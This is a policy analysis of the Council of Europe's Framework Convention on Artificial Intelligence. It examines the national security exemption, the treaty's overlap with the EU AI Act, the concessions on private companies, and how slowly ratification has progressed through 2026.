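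This is a good answer to the charge that the Convention licenses abuse, but it does not explain why the exempt activities need no additional rules. Penninckx's case for a treaty in 2021 relied on experts who thought existing legal instruments were not enough for AI. If they were right about welfare offices, it is hard to see why existing law should be enough for intelligence services, which work in secret and can do an individual at least as much harm. The older treaties protect the same rights, but the AI treaty adds requirements to assess risks in advance and to keep records that let people challenge a system's decisions. The exemption removes these requirements where outsiders are least likely to discover a mistake.

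The reply is also stronger for some states than for others, because a government is bound only by the treaties it has joined. The United States, for example, has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. A government that invokes national security too readily may also do so under any treaty. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that both the Convention and the EU's AI Act could let authorities use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security.

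### The exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This wording is narrower than the Convention's exemption for activities "related to" national security. The two may often lead to the same result, though, because according to the explanatory report, the Convention still covers the other uses of dual-use systems. If an intelligence service and the police both use a system, it must comply with the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects this to be awkward for suppliers, who would have to develop separate versions to benefit from the exclusion.

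The EU also justifies an exemption by the limits of its powers, but for national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. The Council of Europe can make that argument only for defence, so its national security exemption looks more like a political choice. The EU's Court of Justice also interprets such exceptions strictly. In its 2020 ruling, it limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, without private involvement. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's wording conflicts with this ruling. According to Stoyanova, the EU will implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The court's case law may therefore restrain EU governments more than anything in the Convention's Article 3(2).

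The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the trial on the shopping street would come under both instruments. The Act's coverage depends on the setting of the test, while the Convention's depends on whether the test could affect people's rights. A laboratory experiment that exposed real patients' records could therefore fall under the Convention but not the Act, although EU data protection law would still apply.

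## Whether the concessions brought broad ratification

By late November 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the Convention, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it. It needs three more ratifications before it enters into force and binds anyone. Its drafters softened the duty regarding companies and exempted national security largely so that more governments would join.

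### The argument for a looser treaty

A treaty protects people only where governments ratify it. If the CAI had adopted the version that treated companies and public authorities alike, Norway, with fewer than six million people, might well have joined while the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom stayed out. A looser text that those three could ratify would give more than 500 million people some protection, and would apply the full set of duties to most public authorities' use of AI.

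Some governments could not have accepted a strict text even if they had wanted to. The Biden administration, for example, would have needed support from Congress. The Parties to a loose treaty can also make it stricter later through protocols or amendments. Hoxtell adds that broad principles suit countries with little experience of regulating AI because they offer a starting point without heavy administrative costs.

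Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, made this case in a 2024 essay for the think tank Chatham House. As Hoxtell quotes him, AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible" and give potential signatories "room to adapt obligations to their domestic legal frameworks". Hoxtell's interviewees similarly described the opt-in for companies as a way to attract states that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their own firms, a trade-off that European negotiators accepted.

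Hoxtell cites Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe's director for human rights, for a different point, that the cybercrime convention has lasted because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies. Penninckx made a similar argument in 2021, when he wanted a text that would stay relevant and leave room for innovation. Both arguments are about keeping up with technology. They do not imply that a treaty should require less of reluctant governments, and it would be a mistake to read Schneider's argument into Penninckx's notes.

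The weak point in Schneider's argument is the assumption that every additional Party is a gain. Civil society groups warned during the talks that leaving companies out could make the treaty largely symbolic. A government could then take credit for joining without changing anything.

According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those uses. But the EU's member states had not given the Commission a mandate to agree to this, and the Americans eventually gave way. Of the two main concessions, the United States and its allies therefore got flexibility about companies, and the EU and other states got the exemption for national security.

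### Twenty-one signatures and two ratifications

Ten of the 21 signatories signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members outside the EU, and the EU has also signed, so the only members not covered are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. The other five signatories, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, are among the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations. The remaining six have not signed.

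The EU ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, when it ratified three Council of Europe treaties at once, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's November list, as of the 27th, had no new entry for the convention.

In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, Hoxtell thought the Convention was likely to enter into force. For that to happen, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it, but the EU is not a member, so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from members.

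The table lists the two signatories that have ratified, the two others that have made an Article 3 declaration, and the five states that, according to Akin's early 2024 report, had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declaration on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Full application, through the AI Act |
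| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 | 28 October 2026 | None when it signed |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | No | Full application |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | No | Other appropriate measures |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | None yet |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | None yet |
| Israel | 5 September 2024 | No | None yet |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | No | None yet |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | No | None yet |

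All five states that had threatened to stay out signed within six months of the convention opening for signature. This is good evidence that the concession on companies made signing easier. But none of the five has ratified the convention, and the first to ratify was the EU, whose Commission had opposed that concession.

### How the EU ratified

The EU took twenty months to ratify a treaty that it intended to implement through existing laws. The Commission sent its proposal to the member states' governments in June 2025. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The governments approved ratification on 21 April in the Council of the European Union, where they vote on EU decisions and which is separate from the Council of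 Europe. The EU completed the process at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU's 27 member states do not become Parties themselves. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union has the power to join under the EU treaties, because the Convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act and could affect common EU rules. The Union's ratification covers some 450 million people but counts once, as San Marino's would, so the number of ratifications is a poor measure of how many people the treaty protects.

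The EU's ratification counts as one, but the Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. Those votes would have to be written into the Conference's rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. If the EU cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the Union. If they joined, the treaty would gain up to 27 more Parties without covering any new territory.

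If all the other current signatories ratified and had one vote each, the EU would still have a majority, with 27 of 47 votes. That might discourage countries outside Europe from joining. But one of Hoxtell's interviewees expected that if some key states ratified, others might follow to influence the Conference's design. Because the first rules require consensus, a state that ratifies early enough can oppose the EU's request, while one that waits may have to accept what others agreed.

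The decision also requires the Commission to refrain from discussing or taking any position in the Conference on AI activities related to national security, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Council of the European Union also describes these activities as excluded from the Convention's scope, although under the treaty Parties are only exempt from having to apply it to them. The EU is therefore unlikely to object in the Conference if a government interprets the exemption too broadly.

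### What the declarations commit governments to

Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made Article 3 declarations by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database. Bosnia and Herzegovina had made none when it signed, so its declaration was due when it ratified five days later. The Council of Europe did not mention a declaration in its notice of the ratification.

Norway committed in one sentence to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any, and its declaration otherwise repeats the wording of the treaty. Other governments may have to wait for Ukraine's first report to the Conference to learn what it intends to do.

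The EU's declaration is more specific. The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, by implementing the AI Act. This covers an American firm that sells AI software in Germany, even if the United States never ratifies the convention. Other EU laws "may also apply", and the Council of the European Union lists several, including those on discrimination, data protection and defective products.

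The declaration creates no new duty for the bank that uses biased hiring software. The AI Act already classes recruitment software as high-risk, and its rules for such systems apply to both the software's maker and the bank. A rejected applicant can also rely on EU discrimination law. The Act would do less for customers of an online shop whose software charged some ethnic groups more, because it does not generally treat personalised pricing as high-risk. In that case, the EU would have to meet its obligations mainly through other laws.

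In practice, full application therefore means that the EU considers its existing law good enough. The decision is a little more cautious, stating that the scope and substance of the Convention and the Act coincide "to a large extent". The treaty could matter more if the EU later relaxed the AI Act, because the remaining law would still have to satisfy Chapters II to VI unless the EU amended its declaration, which it may do at any time. Those chapters are broad enough to allow a good deal of relaxation, but dropping complaint procedures altogether, for instance, would be hard to reconcile with the treaty.

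### The United States since signing

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, on the day it opened for signature. In a December 2025 brief, GPPi called ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely" and warned that other states might follow the United States in avoiding the convention. By then Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. That order had made it easier for American negotiators to accept duties for public bodies and their contractors.

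The United States had to do little to sign the convention, since it could leave its Article 3 declaration until ratification. To ratify, an American government would have to say publicly how it would deal with companies.

The absence of the United States weakens the argument for a looser treaty more than any other state's would, because the negotiators changed the clause on companies mainly to meet American objections. It also means the treaty doesn't cover the public authorities of the country with the most powerful AI industry. The negotiators could hardly have foreseen this absence in March 2024, when Biden was still in office. They were making concessions to an administration that wanted democracies to agree on how their governments should use AI, and they could not bind the next one.

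### The Global Public Policy Institute's study

In a November 2025 study for GPPi, Hoxtell supports the view that the compromises attracted signatories but is doubtful about what they will achieve. He interviewed seven people online in July and August 2025: a government negotiator, two members of the CAI's Bureau, a Commission representative, a civil society representative, a private sector representative and an AI expert. He judged the treaty on its robustness, effectiveness and democratic quality.

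Hoxtell rates the design well on robustness, meaning its ability to survive political and technological change, partly because governments can fit broad principles into different legal systems. He is more pessimistic about its effectiveness. He expects states to implement the principles unevenly and thinks the exemptions leave gaps where AI is most likely to affect people's rights. GPPi's brief a month later called the compromises "politically necessary to secure broad participation" but criticised the gaps they left.

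The study is useful evidence of what negotiators thought they were doing, but seven anonymous interviews cannot establish that the compromises were necessary. Several interviewees had helped make the deal and had reason to remember it as unavoidable. The study's claims about effectiveness could only be predictions, because nobody had ratified the convention yet.

It also treats private companies as outside the treaty, so it judges effectiveness by what happens in the public sector. This was too simple even in 2025, since every Party must address the risks from companies in some way, and it describes the EU poorly now that the EU has chosen to apply the treaty fully to companies. But the AI Act would have regulated companies in Europe without the Convention, so the EU's choice is weaker evidence against Hoxtell's pessimism than it first appears. His criticism of the national security exemption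 still stands, because no declaration about companies can narrow that exemption.

### Why slow ratification does not settle the question

A stricter text might have driven states away, even though they have not yet joined under the looser one. The concessions were unnecessary only if about as many states would have joined without them, and the threats of early 2024 suggest that fewer would have. The five governments may have been bluffing, but the EU wanted a global treaty and would have taken a risk by assuming so.

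Ratification can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the treaty's text. Governments change, parliaments have other priorities, and officials have to check whether existing laws comply. The cybercrime convention, which needed the same number of ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and came into force in July 2004. The United States ratified it only in 2006. At 27 months, the AI treaty is behind that pace, but not far enough behind to assume it will fail.

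The concession on companies has weakened protection only slightly so far. Norway and the EU have both chosen full application, so in principle people there lose nothing. People lose protection in countries that would have ratified a strict treaty but now choose other measures, and Ukraine is the only signatory known to have made that choice. The national security exemption weakens protection more, because every Party can use it, including those with strong protections in other areas. It is also the concession most likely to have secured a ratification, since the EU's governments insisted on it and the EU then ratified.

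The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan are a better test than the United States of whether the concession on companies worked. They backed the American position, obtained the flexibility they wanted and have signed. The United States often signs human rights treaties without ratifying them, as with the American Convention on Human Rights. If the other three have still not ratified several years after the treaty enters into force, it will be hard to argue that the concession worked.
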